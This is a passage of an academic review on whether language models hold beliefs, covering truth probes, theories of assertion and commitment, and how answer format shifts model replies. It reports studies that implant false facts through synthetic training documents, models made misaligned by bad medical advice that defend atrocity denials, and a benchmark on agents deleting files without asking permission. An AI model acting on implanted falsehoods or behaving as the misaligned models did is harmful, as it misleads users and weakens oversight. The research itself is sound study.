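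*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compares truth probes trained on statements alone with probes trained on statements with an added instruction, such as a request to judge whether the statement is correct. For simple recall of facts, the directions found with an instruction were almost perpendicular to those found without one. On some other tasks, the two sets of directions became more alike in the last layers. Probes trained without an instruction transferred unevenly to prompts that had one, but their performance did not collapse.

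Two probes may have different directions even if they detect the same belief. If true and false statements differ in many activations, one probe may rely on some of them and the other probe on others. Their directions could then be nearly perpendicular even though both probes detect parts of the same pattern. Testing whether a probe still works in a new setting is therefore more informative than measuring the angle between the directions.

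The probe of Jang and colleagues is still the best evidence that something carries over between formats. It worked across words, letters and sentences but needed a correction for the negated question. If the model has a judgement that several formats share, mixed with information about how to express it, that would also explain the uneven transfer in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* better than a single fixed truth direction or a separate state for every prompt.

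The overlap gives representationalists a reason to think that some answers in different formats express one belief. It does not yet justify treating a probe as a direct reading of that belief, because the instruction can change how the probe should be read even when the judgement stays the same. The evidence for a shared judgement comes from small models and only three formats, and the tool calls that Esakkiraja and colleagues steered did not test a factual belief. None of these studies showed that a state that produces "no" to the Sydney question also makes the model send the traveller to Canberra.

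## The view that belief requires commitment to what an answer means

On the most demanding view of belief, a speaker does not fully believe an answer unless they take responsibility for what it means. An actor can say "Canberra is the capital of Australia" as a line in a play, and a sound engineer can say it to test a microphone, without either of them asserting it. On this view, a model that picks "B" from a list has done no more than they have, because choosing an answer, however consistently, is not asserting it.

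### What an assertion commits a speaker to

The philosopher Robert Brandom describes language use as a "game of giving and asking for reasons". According to *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), which applies this account to language models, a speaker who asserts something undertakes a commitment, and the other people in the conversation keep score. They note what the speaker is committed to and judge whether the speaker has good enough reasons to be entitled to it. Bolder claims need better reasons, and *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) warns that readers may build on an overconfident claim as if it were well supported.

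Commitment to a claim includes commitment to what follows from it. As *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out, nobody can coherently claim that Paris is the capital of France and deny that it is a French city. A model can prefer "B" over "A" without being committed to any further claim.

This would be too strict as a theory of all belief. A dog can believe that its bowl is full, and the Muscovite who silently opposed Stalin's purges believed something without asserting it. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, distinguishes two kinds of belief. A basic belief is a disposition to respond as if something were true, and animals have many of these. A "superbelief" is a commitment to use a sentence as a premise in conscious reasoning and to act on the results. For example, someone who accepts that they should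 avoid monosodium glutamate, and that a brand of crackers contains it, will conclude that they should avoid the crackers. The Muscovite could reason about the purges in this way without saying a word. Commitment is a much more plausible requirement for superbeliefs than for basic beliefs, so the question for a model is whether it ever commits to using its answers as premises.

### Arguments that chatbots cannot assert

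*AI assertion* (Butlin and Viebahn, 2025) sets two requirements for being able to assert. A speaker's outputs must have a descriptive function, which is roughly the function of being true or informative. The people the speaker talks to must also be able to sanction the speaker. A model trained only to predict text fails the first requirement, because its outputs serve only to continue a passage plausibly. Further training for correctness may give a model's outputs the right function, but Butlin and Viebahn think that people cannot sanction even these models.

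*Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) sets out three conditions for sanctioning a speaker: people must keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. People can track how reliable a chatbot is, and human ratings during training shape its later answers. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that losing credibility is bad for a chatbot, since it would probably have to be conscious or care about something for that to be true. They imagine a thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings and recalibrates itself after enough complaints. Nobody would call its readings assertions, even though it responds to criticism.

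Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, reaches the same conclusion on ethical grounds. When an assertion succeeds, the speaker cares about getting things right for the hearer, which is a form of respect that the hearer ought to return. Almotahari argues that we do not owe language models such respect, so they cannot be showing it to us. We may still learn from them, perhaps as we learn the time from a reliable clock. Almotahari also quotes Freiman and Miller, who argue that an airport announcement has the same function and gives passengers the same knowledge whether an employee or a computer makes it, so if the employee's counts as an assertion, the computer's should too. Almotahari replies that asserting something involves giving one's word, which a computer cannot do.

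Frankish is more willing to attribute beliefs to models but equally strict about assertion. When Frankish asked ChatGPT 3.5 where the novelist Balzac was married, it answered Berdychiv, in Ukraine. It also replied that the bride was there that day, that Balzac was not in Rome, and that a fan who wanted to see the place should go to Berdychiv. Frankish argues that the only practical way to predict all these replies is to attribute to the model the belief that Balzac was married in Berdychiv. But a model has no needs that informing people would serve, so Frankish sees no reason to attribute a desire to inform them. A desire to play a "chat game" is enough to explain the replies, just as a desire to play chess is enough to explain a chess computer's moves. On this view, when the model writes that Balzac was married in Berdychiv, it believes this but does not assert it.

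Part of this argument is out of date, though the point about needs still stands. Frankish wrote in 2024 that models did not use their conclusions outside the conversation, but models that work as agents now act on the conclusions they write. If such a model writes that Canberra is the capital and books a flight there on that basis, it has used the sentence as a premise.

### Shanahan's caution about the word "believes"

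The cognitive scientist Murray Shanahan is often read as denying that models have beliefs. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), he describes a man, Bob, and a simple chatbot, BOT, who both answer that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Bob means to tell his friend Alice something, and he could consult a map or debate the answer with her, whereas BOT produces a likely continuation of the text and has no way to check it. Shanahan concluded that BOT does not, properly speaking, have beliefs.

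Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, explains that this was a point about the word "belief", which is not always appropriate for a model even where it would be for a person who gave the same answer. People ordinarily use the word in situations where they can find things out. For example, someone asks whether a pot is full of water, and another person walks over, looks in and reports back. Shanahan thinks less caution is needed as systems gain vision, tools and bodies. By that standard, an agent that looks up Australia's capital before booking a flight calls for much less caution than BOT. The warning still applies fully when a researcher compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no", because the model has no opportunity to check anything.

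### Arguments on the other side

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen respond to the common doubt that a model's words have no connection with the world because it has encountered only text. They draw on a tradition in philosophy that explains reference by a word's history. Someone who has only read about Canberra can still refer to the city, because a chain of earlier uses connects the name to it. The text that models learn from has the same history, which may be enough for their words to refer too. If they are right, "Canberra" in a model's reply refers to the city. But the actor's line also refers to Canberra, so reference alone does not make a reply an assertion.

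Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend a much stronger claim in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). They start from the observation that chatbots answer questions and make suggestions. They argue that answering a question implies knowledge, and that knowledge implies belief. In earlier work, which Williams and Bayne discuss, Cappelen and Dever called current theories of assertion "parochial" and "too anthropocentric". The argument from answering to belief depends on what "answer" means. Chatbots certainly answer questions in the sense of producing suitable replies, but so does a talking clock. Butlin and Viebahn will deny that chatbots answer questions in the sense of telling somebody something.

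Others look for a position in between. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory, 2023) treats conversation with a chatbot as a game of make-believe, in which outputs that literally mean nothing have a meaning within the fiction. Williams and Bayne object that this leaves no real difference between a chatbot and a calculator. They prefer to call chatbots "proto-asserters", like a toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks what she did today. The toddler understands some of what an adult would and responds to some corrections, so it seems arbitrary to pick a day when she starts to assert things. Marsili similarly suggests that machine utterances satisfy different conceptions of assertion to different degrees. A graded account also lets researchers study the components of assertion one at a time.

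### What output can and cannot settle

*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) states that a model which outputs "Paris is the capital of France" has made no commitment that it is prepared to defend or for which anyone can hold it responsible. These are two separate claims. Researchers can test whether a model defends an answer by challenging the answer, but whether anyone can rightly hold the model responsible is a normative question that no test of its output can settle.

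Suppose two airlines run identical copies of a model, and only one promises to honour what its copy tells customers. Customers can hold only that airline to the replies, even though both copies give the same ones. Even then, the commitment seems to belong to the airline rather than the model. Some philosophers generalize this and treat chatbots as proxies that speak for their owners, as a press officer speaks for a minister. Williams and Bayne reply that in most conversations nobody at the company has composed or approved the answer. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* adds that the commitments people make in speech always attach to the particular speaker. On that account, making the owner liable does not replace a commitment by the speaker.

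The behavioural signs of commitment are easier to study. According to Williams and Bayne, people expect someone who asserts a claim to defend it against reasonable challenges, explain the reasons for it, avoid contradicting it a moment later, and retract it if it proves unsupported. Williams and Bayne judge that advanced chatbots do all this to an impressive degree. A speaker should also use the claim when reasoning about other questions it bears on.

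A related ability is recognizing that asserting something presents the speaker as believing it. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that nobody can sensibly assert "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", although both halves could be true. The second half denies the belief that the first half conveys. The oddness disappears if the speaker is only reading "It is raining" from a worksheet and then adds that they don't believe it.

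Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested 12 models on 200 sentences of this kind, all spoken by someone called Robin. Nearly all the models, like people, accepted the sentences as making sense less often than ordinary ones and more often than plain contradictions. When Robin read the claim from a worksheet, acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points with written reasoning and 40 without. Acceptance of ordinary sentences rose by only 6 and 15 points, so most of the models distinguished asserting from reading aloud.

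The models did not seem to do so by thinking about Robin. Zheng and colleagues asked them what Robin would say in each of 12 situations, and separately asked which situations she might be in if she had said the odd sentence. With reasoning switched on, the four model families accepted between 27 and 58 per cent of the situations in which, by their own ratings, she would not have said it. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku named Moore in more than 89 per cent of their written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and not as a requirement on speakers. Since every question was about Robin, the study does not show whether models apply that requirement to their own statements.

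### How deeply a model holds an implanted fact

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) ran the fullest test of the behavioural signs in *Believe It or Not*. They introduced 24 false facts, one at a time, into Llama 3.3 70B, a large open model, so that they knew where each claim came from. Some were plausible news stories, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join BRICS. Others were technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air. The least plausible, such as gravity following an inverse-cube law, contradicted basic knowledge.

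The researchers compared three ways to introduce a fact to a model. In the first, they described the fact in a persuasive prompt. In the second, they edited the model's weights directly to change what it associated with a subject. In the third, they trained the model on about 40,000 artificial documents, including news articles and textbooks, written as if the fact were true. They mixed these documents with the same number of ordinary web pages.

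They use *belief depth* to mean how closely the result resembles something the model learned in its original training. They measured how widely the model applies the fact, how well the fact survives scrutiny, and how closely the model's internal activations for it resemble those for known truths. To test the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, they had the model write software for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Another model judged whether the replies fitted the false temperature or the true one.

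Prompting and training on documents both passed this application test for most facts, while direct editing did poorly throughout. Training on the gravity claim even affected the model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Someone who looked only at such tasks might conclude that a prompted model and a trained one believed the claim equally.

The researchers told the models that their training had included something false and asked for an answer from first principles. In another test, a second model pointed out contradictions over four turns of debate. Prompted models often gave up the claim, while models trained on documents mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the opposing model. Longer reasoning also made little difference. Qwen3-32B had been trained to accept the baking claim, and it still chose 450°F after its reasoning included the fact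 that 350°F is common advice.

The internal evidence is less clear. Ordinary truth probes classified most of the false claims as true whether the model had been prompted or trained on documents, so they did not detect the difference seen in the debates. Slocum and colleagues then trained stricter probes on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to find any single direction that separated implanted falsehoods from truths. These probes identified most of the falsehoods but failed on the most plausible ones, including every event from after the model's original training. Slocum and colleagues caution that a detectable difference need not mean disbelief, because the artificial documents also differ from ordinary text in style.

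### The model that changed its mind about gravity

Gravity follows an inverse-square law, so doubling the distance between two objects cuts the force to a quarter. Under an inverse-cube law, the force would fall to an eighth. After training on documents that described the cube law, the model used it to solve physics problems. But when the researchers gave the model a text stating the law and asked what was false in the text, the model could identify the law as the error.

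The request for a critique may have helped, since it implies that the text contains a mistake. But models trained on more plausible falsehoods usually failed to find them given the same request, so the request cannot be the whole explanation. The model must also have kept the correct law in some usable form. Training apparently added the cube law without removing the square law, and the task determined which one the model used.

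The model wrote free text in both tasks, so the answer format stayed the same. A researcher who gave it only physics problems, and varied the format between lettered options, numbers and sentences, might have found the cube law every time and concluded that the model believed it. The researcher would then have missed the disagreement that appeared when the task changed.

An interpretationist can call this a borderline case, since neither law predicts everything the model does. The commitment view is more precise, because it requires anyone who calculates with a law and then calls it false to withdraw either the calculation or the criticism. The model violated this rule if the speaker is the trained model, but not if each conversation has its own speaker. A follow-up could put both tasks into one conversation and then ask the model whether its earlier solution still stands. Correcting the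 solution would be a sign that the model treats both answers as its own.

### Speaking in character

Role-play raises the problem of sincerity directly, because a model can fluently make a character's claims without being committed to them. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play ten historical figures, including Darwin, and five typical people of past eras. They collected statements that the character would have accepted but are false today, such as that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether.

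They compared several ways to give a model a character, including prompts and training on 300 questions answered in character. A more thorough method, Open Character Training, starts from a written description of the character's voice and worldview. It trains the model to prefer replies that fit the description, then trains it further on the character's reflections about itself. The researchers also studied *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples, here bad medical advice, behaves badly in unrelated areas.

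For the main behavioural test, they placed a false claim in the model's own reply and then responded, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Another model judged whether the tested model stood by the claim. They also asked questions whose answers depended on the claim, and used truth probes to measure how far training had moved false claims towards the true ones. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B. On the probe scale, 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

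| Training | Defended the false claim | Reasoned from it | Shift in probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-character answers | 14% | 35% | .05 |
| Open Character Training | 62% | 70% | .12 |
| Emergent misalignment | 56% | 82% | .28 |

The misaligned model faced a different set of false claims, including denials of historical atrocities, so small differences between its results and the others mean little. The gap between the two kinds of character training is easier to interpret. After training on in-character answers, the model identified itself as the character 98 per cent of the time but abandoned most of the character's mistaken claims at the first challenge, often while still speaking as the character. It defended 65 per cent of the claims that both the character and modern science accept, so it wasn't giving in to every challenge.

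This looks like performance without commitment. Open Character Training made the model much more likely to defend the character's errors, and it raised the rate at which the model denied facts discovered after the character's time by 37.5 percentage points. A model can therefore play the same outward role with very different degrees of commitment, and asking it who it is would not reveal how committed it is.

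The researchers wrote each claim into the model's reply, which weakens the test more as a measure of commitment than of belief. The model had not chosen to make these claims, so it may back down because they were not its own. A fairer test would challenge claims that the model had produced itself.

### Training on first-person reactions

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, tried to instil a belief in models without training them to state it. They drew on the theory behind cognitive behavioural therapy, which holds that a core belief such as "I am incapable" shapes how people react to events, explain them and cope with them. They trained ten open models on about 340 short reactions to everyday situations, such as a late bus, all written from one of six core beliefs.

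The researchers then gave the models a questionnaire with six possible replies to each situation, one for each belief. They counted the reply with the highest average log-probability per token as the model's choice. On kinds of question that the training had not covered, such as why something happened, the models chose the reply that matched the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before training, when the rate was about 17 per cent, which is chance.

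The belief also affected behaviour unrelated to the questionnaire. Models trained on "incapable" reactions answered "I don't know" to factual questions more often than models trained on "capable" ones, although none of the training examples contained such questions. On questions that both versions could answer correctly, the "incapable" models said "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often. A person who sincerely said "I'm no good at this" might hold back in the same way.

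The shift also depended on how the researchers presented the training sentences. In Llama 3.1 8B, it was 22 points when the sentences were the model's own replies, 16.5 when they were the reported thoughts of a man called Sam, and 11 when they were examples on a therapy worksheet. This resembles the difference between asserting a sentence and reading it aloud, but speaking for oneself cannot be the only cause, because the presentations also differed in layout and sentences in the model's own thought record produced a smaller shift than Sam's thoughts did.

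Two further results count against reading the questionnaire as a direct measure of belief. First, when Wu and colleagues subtracted the score that each reply received after a neutral prompt, the shift in Llama 3.1 8B fell from 22 points to 6.1 and no longer favoured the trained belief specifically. So much of the training's effect was to make certain replies more likely in any situation. That could be a habit of wording, the kind of bias that Zhao and colleagues' calibration removes, though a low opinion of oneself should also appear in many situations. Second, the answer format mattered. On standard psychological scales that asked for ratings, the trained models gave more negative or more positive answers overall, but their ratings did not distinguish feeling incapable from feeling worthless or unlovable. The "I don't know" answers are better evidence, because they come from a different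 task and the researchers predicted the effect.

### Firmness and responsiveness to reasons

A model may defend a claim because it is committed to the claim or because training has made the claim hard to dislodge. The claim's origin in training does not settle which, since people also get most of their beliefs from school and books. The difference should appear in how the model responds to reasons. Brandom holds that a speaker has to defend a claim against poor objections and give it up in response to a good one.

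Some of the firmest models do badly on this measure. A version of Llama 3.3 70B whose training had made it misaligned defended 56 per cent of its false claims, but only 35 per cent of the true statements that Sturgeon and colleagues challenged in the same way. Models without this training defended true statements more often than false ones. A speaker sensitive to reasons would not find falsehoods easier to defend than truths, so the training explains this model's firmness better than commitment does.

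The document-trained models are harder to judge. They kept false claims when their opponent in the debate had the better arguments, which could be stubbornness or could be what a responsible speaker would do with misleading evidence. A person who had read thousands of textbooks and news reports that all gave 450°F as the normal temperature for baking a cake would have good reason to doubt one stranger who disagreed. The model's evidence for the false claim may be just as overwhelming.

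The challenge used by Sturgeon and colleagues, "Many experts disagree", cannot separate these explanations because it contains no argument, and Wu and colleagues did not test responses to contrary evidence. A better experiment would challenge the same claim with good and bad objections of equal length and insistence. A committed speaker should abandon the claim more often after good objections. If training has merely fixed the claim in place, the model should keep it about equally often after either kind. A model that tends to please the user should abandon it after both.

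How a model behaves after it withdraws an answer would be just as informative. A model that takes back "Sydney is the capital" should also stop giving answers that depend on that claim, including in formats the conversation has not used. If it apologizes for the mistake but then books a flight to Sydney for a user who asked to fly to the capital, it is still acting on the claim it withdrew.

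## How much answers change when only the format changes

Suppose a model answers "no" when asked if Sydney is Australia's capital, but rates its agreement with the statement "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as 4 out of 5. Someone who thinks the model has beliefs can treat the 4 as noise, a small effect of the rating scale that leaves the belief unchanged. A sceptic can treat it as a sign that the model never had a belief about this. The question may also have changed with the format, in which case both answers could fit a single belief.

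A simple formula helps to tell these explanations apart. Suppose the log-odds of "yes" are the sum of a pull from the question, $b_q$, and a pull from the format, $c_f$:

$$\delta_{q,f} = b_q + c_f$$

If the model has no preference on a question ($b_q = 0$), a format pull of 1 raises the probability of "yes" from .50 to .73. If it strongly prefers "yes" ($b_q = 4$), the same pull raises the probability only from .982 to .993. So if format effects are noise around a belief, they should be largest where the model's preference is weak, and answers in one format should still help predict answers in another. If there is no belief, answers in one format should not help predict answers in another. If changing the format changes the question, the answers should shift in a way that fits the new question.

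### Letter probabilities and written answers

The mildest change leaves the prompt alone and alters only how the researcher reads the answer. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave six open models 414 survey questions about public issues, each with lettered options. They compared the most probable letter for the first token with the answer the model went on to write. The two disagreed 66.2 per cent of the time in the smallest Llama 2 model (7 billion parameters) and 13.3 per cent of the time in the largest (70 billion). On MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, the rates for the same two models were 51.4 and 13.2 per cent.

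In some of the mismatches between first-token probabilities and written answers, the probabilities favoured one letter but the model then declined to answer. Others came from imitating an example. When the instructions included a sample question that ended "Answer: C", the first-token probabilities of the largest Llama 2 model favoured C about 85 per cent of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly over the options.

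A sequel, *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), found that written answers were also steadier than first-token answers in models where the two often disagreed. The researchers shuffled the options and calculated the entropy of the answers, which is zero if a model always gives the same one. For Gemma 7B, entropy was .87 for the first token and .56 for the written answer. For Mistral 7B, whose first-token and written answers rarely disagreed, it was .52 for both. Gemma's gap arose partly because it usually began its reply by repeating the word "Answer:", so its first token was not a letter. Reading a later token helped a little, but the written answers were still steadier.

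These are old models, but Sun and Zhang (2026) explain why the two measures need not conflict in a more recent study, *From Model Choice to Model Belief*. They asked GPT-4o to choose Pampers nappies, Huggies nappies or neither. From the probabilities at the first token that settles the choice, such as the "P" in "I would choose P…", they calculated the finite-answer distribution, in which option $j$ has probability $b(j)$. They prove that the average of $b(j)$ over many replies equals the rate at which the model chooses $j$, provided that it samples at temperature 1. This is because the model picks $j$ with probability $b(j)$ after a given opening, such as "I would choose", so averaging over all possible openings gives its overall rate of choosing $j$.

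In 16,000 replies from GPT-4o, the two measures gave almost identical results, and they also converged in the newer GPT-5.2. Sun and Zhang call $b$ "model belief", but they take no position on whether models have beliefs.

Most of the mismatch in the older studies therefore probably came from reading the wrong token, so it is weak evidence against belief. Researchers can still make this mistake with newer models, as Guo and colleagues' Qwen3 forecasts showed.

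### Five ways to ask for the same decision

A harder test keeps the situation and the possible answers the same but changes how the prompt presents them. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) asked ten models whether an AI assistant should go ahead with a proposed action. In one situation, a user wants the assistant to clean up generated files in a Downloads folder, and the proposed action is to permanently delete a thumbnail image. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse.

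Pochampally presented 48 situations in five versions: a standard list of the four options, the same list with the order balanced, a concise list, a policy-style list, and an open-ended question. Each model answered every version of each situation five times. The table gives the largest change from the standard list in how often a model chose to act. The other columns come from a further test in which the models had to carry out the tasks themselves.

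| Model | Largest shift in acting (points) | Asked permission when judging | Asked the user when acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52.5 | 10.0% | 0.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 47.5 | 15.8% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.0 | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 23.8 | 47.5% | 4.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 17.5 | 23.4% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17.1 | 40.0% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11.7 | 32.5% | 20.0% |
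| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.3 | 19.2% | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.3 | 24.6% | 14.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.2 | 23.3% | 16.3% |

Opus's 4.2-point shift is a net change of about 10 answers out of 240, compared with 126 for GPT-OSS-20B. The policy-style list caused the largest shift in eight of the ten models, and the open question caused it in the other two, Flash-Lite and Qwen. Technical errors spoiled 130 of Qwen's open answers, which may have inflated its figure.

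We can judge how serious these shifts are by comparing them with the effect of changing the facts. Pochampally also tested whether models were less willing to act when the user could not undo the action. Opus acted 63.3 points less often on average, a drop about 15 times as large as its largest format shift. GPT-OSS-20B acted only 16.7 points less often, which is less than a third of its format shift. The comparison is rough because some of the pairs of situations also differed in other ways. Still, it is reasonable to call the format effect noise in Opus, whereas in GPT-OSS-20B it is larger than the effect of a fact that ought to matter.

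Models that more often gave the same answer when asked again also shifted less between formats. Across the ten models, the rank correlation between the largest shift and the share of situations with five identical answers was −.733. The noise explanation predicts this, since both chance and a small effect of format can easily change an answer when the preference is weak. The models were about as consistent in situations where three human annotators had split two to one as in those where all three agreed, so a model's weak preferences are not simply due to questions that people also find difficult.

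Individual answers can also change without much change in the overall rate of acting. When Pochampally balanced the order of the options, the squared error between Opus's answers and the annotators' votes fell by .178. For Luna it fell by .242, almost as much as the .248 for GPT-OSS-20B. The error would have stayed the same if the answers had. Some answers must have changed in opposite directions or switched between the three ways of not acting, so format affects Opus's answers more than the 4.2-point change in its rate of acting suggests.

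When the models had to carry out the tasks, all ten asked for permission less often than they had when judging. The Claude and GPT-5.6 models still asked at least 59 per cent as often as before, while the other five asked less than 30 per cent as often. More than the format had changed, however, because the models had to construct their own action instead of seeing a proposed one, and the prompt never mentioned permission. Still, the more often a model had chosen to act in a situation when judging, the more likely it was to use the proposed tool there, with correlations from .410 to .747. The same tendency may underlie both judging and acting, with a lower threshold for going ahead when the model does the work itself.

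### Rating scales and free text

Switching to a rating scale or free text can change more than the threshold. Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, gave three small open models 360 questions designed to detect gender stereotypes. In one, a boy and a girl stay behind after a maths class. The girl finds the class too easy, and the boy is afraid of failing because maths is too hard. When asked who is bad at maths, Gemma 3 12B chose "Undetermined" from a list but answered "The boy" in free text. On a rating scale, it strongly disagreed that the boy is bad at maths. No single belief about the boy easily fits all three replies.

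The format also changed which model appeared most biased. Mistral 7B was the most biased of the three with lettered options and the least biased in free text. This reversal was larger than the effect of reordering the options or asking for reasons. The researchers also compared the models with Americans who had answered 158 survey questions about gender. Mistral's answers were closest to the Americans' answers with lettered options and in free text, but furthest on rating scales.

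The answers differ partly because each format makes some replies easier than others. In free text, the models more often answered that the story did not give enough information to decide, or avoided answering. On rating scales, they often gave strong ratings both for and against the stereotype, and these cancelled out in the average. An unsure human respondent would more often have chosen the midpoint.

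A scale can also change the logic of the question. Someone choosing from a list has to say that men are more honest in high office, that women are, or that there is no difference, while someone rating "men are more honest" and "women are more honest" separately can disagree with both. Merzlyakova and colleagues acknowledge that rating on their scale may therefore have been a different task from choosing from their list. The way they converted ratings for comparison with the survey also made the models look closer to people than they otherwise would have.

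Samway and colleagues compared the same two formats in their study of human rights. They looked at the full spread of ratings as well as the average, because a model that always answers 3 has the same average as one that alternates between 1 and 5. Llama 3.3 70B gave very different answers in the two formats in every language they tested, while Qwen 2.5 72B gave similar ones. The models are almost the same size, so size cannot explain the difference. Sampling might explain some of it, because the researchers read Llama's ratings directly from its probabilities but sampled its free text at a temperature of 0.6, which makes the most likely replies more frequent.

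They also compared 11 models with four people on 20 scenarios. On the rating scale, no model differed significantly from the people. In free text, nine did, and most of those were more willing than the people to endorse restrictions on rights. Twenty scenarios are too few to show that the models agreed with people on the scale. Still, free text made models look less biased in the gender study but less like people in this one, so we cannot assume either format reliably makes models look better.

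### One-word replies and stated probabilities

Sun and Zhang found that the length of the reply can also affect a model's choices. They fixed the price of Huggies at 30 cents, varied the price of Pampers from 25 to 40 cents, and asked GPT-4o to choose between them 1,000 times at each price. When it could reply freely, it almost always chose Pampers while they were cheaper, and chose them about half the time at 34 cents. When it had to answer in one word, its choices changed more abruptly with price, and it came closer to always choosing the same brand at any given price.

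About 95 per cent of the free replies began with one of ten openings, such as "I would choose" and "I would buy", none of which gave any reasons before naming the brand. The difference must therefore come from those few opening words or from the instruction to answer in one word, rather than from the model using a free reply to weigh the options.

Asking for probabilities had a larger effect. GPT-4o gave a probability between .42 and .49 of choosing Pampers at every price, including prices at which it almost always chose them. Each figure is an average of 1,000 replies, so random variation cannot explain the gap. The model may have no access to its own tendency to choose, or it may have answered for shoppers in general, for whom a nearly even split is plausible.

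Smolin and Wilder, by contrast, found that the most capable models' stated probabilities predicted their decisions well. GPT-4o is an older model, and the kinds of question also differed. A model can be more or less sure that a patient has kidney disease, but there is no fact about which brand an imaginary shopper should buy.

### An option for "cannot tell"

A list of options can also leave out the answer a model would otherwise give. *MuSeToM* (Chan, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell when a character in a story should change a belief. In one story, a barista named Noor believes a jug contains oat milk, then notices a carton of almond milk nearby. The carton is relevant but doesn't show what is in the jug, so Noor should keep her belief.

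In a small experiment, the researchers used 30 stories, each with three clues: one that justified a change of belief, one that was relevant but insufficient, and one that was irrelevant. They asked four models about every clue in four ways. The original question asked whether the event had caused the character to change their belief, while a neutral version asked which option best described whether the belief had changed. The researchers asked each question with and without an option for when there was not enough information to tell. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the models answered that the belief had changed.

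| Question | Sufficient clue | Insufficient clue | Irrelevant clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.7 | 41.7 | 17.5 |
| Neutral | 70.8 | 33.3 | 11.7 |
| Original, with "cannot tell" | 59.2 | 35.0 | 8.3 |
| Neutral, with "cannot tell" | 66.7 | 27.5 | 8.3 |

The percentages changed, but the three kinds of clue ranked in the same order in all four versions. The gap between insufficient and irrelevant clues stayed between 19.2 and 26.7 points. The models' judgements about the strength of the evidence therefore held across formats, even though their answers about particular clues often changed.

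Adding the "cannot tell" option mostly reduced "no" answers. With the original question and an insufficient clue, 38.3 per cent of answers were "cannot tell", while the share saying that the belief had changed fell by only 6.7 points. The share saying that it had not changed must therefore have fallen by about 32 points. Apparently, the model would have answered many of the original "no" cases with "cannot tell" if it had been given that option.

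When the clue was sufficient, the option also reduced the share of correct answers ("changed") by 17.5 percentage points with the original question but by only 4.1 with the neutral one. Each model answered each version only once, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

One apparent format effect in the full benchmark may instead come from the answer options. Across 18 models, 48.1 per cent of yes/no answers indicated that an insufficient clue had changed the character's belief. When the models instead chose the character's new belief from a list, about 74 per cent of their answers differed from the original belief. But the list included an option for the character now being unsure. If we count that option as no change of belief, the figure falls to about 47 per cent, almost the same as for the yes/no question. The similar averages suggest that the models distinguished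 doubt from a change of belief but could not express this in the yes/no format, though they do not prove that the individual answers matched.

### The comparison with human surveys

People's answers also depend on format. As Merzlyakova and colleagues note, survey researchers have known for decades that the order of options, the design of a scale and small changes in wording can alter the attitudes people report. In an American experiment from the early 1940s, many more people said the country should "not allow" speeches against democracy than said it should "forbid" them.

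People's survey answers can be similarly unstable. In the 1960s, the political scientist Philip Converse examined surveys that had put the same questions to the same Americans over several years. On some issues, many people changed their answers seemingly at random. Converse argued that they had no real opinion and had made up an answer because an interviewer asked for one. He called these answers "non-attitudes". Christopher Achen, another political scientist, later replied that vague questions can produce the same instability in people who do have opinions. The dispute about language models is essentially the same, over whether unstable answers reflect an absence of belief or an unreliable measurement.

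Converse could detect non-attitudes by repeating a question after two years, because people forget their earlier answer and may have to make up a new one. A model starts from the same state each time, so changing the format is closer to Converse's method than repeating the question is.

We do not conclude from such effects that people lack beliefs, so the same effects alone cannot show that a model lacks them. Interpretationists and representationalists can use this argument to answer the objection that any dependence on format rules out belief. The argument is less useful for defending the commitment view, which requires a speaker to notice a contradiction and withdraw one of the answers, because none of these studies gave a model the chance to do that.

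The argument also applies only to questions on which people waver. Someone who knows that Canberra is Australia's capital does not switch to Sydney when the answers are labelled A and B. People are more likely to waver when they have not thought about a question or when its terms are vague, as with whether to "forbid" a speech. A model's changing answers about whether to delete a file without asking are a similar case. Gemma's replies about the maths class are harder to excuse, because the story gives the answer.

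### Which effects shrink in better models

Format effects are smallest where something in the prompt determines the answer. Pochampally gave three models written policies on when to act and when to ask. Their accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of case, was between 97.3 and 100 per cent, and stayed at 97 per cent or above when the facts were reworded. One of the three, Flash-Lite, had shifted its decisions by 23.8 points between formats when it had no policy to follow. In 12 situations that plainly lacked a necessary fact, all ten models asked for that fact in all 600 replies.

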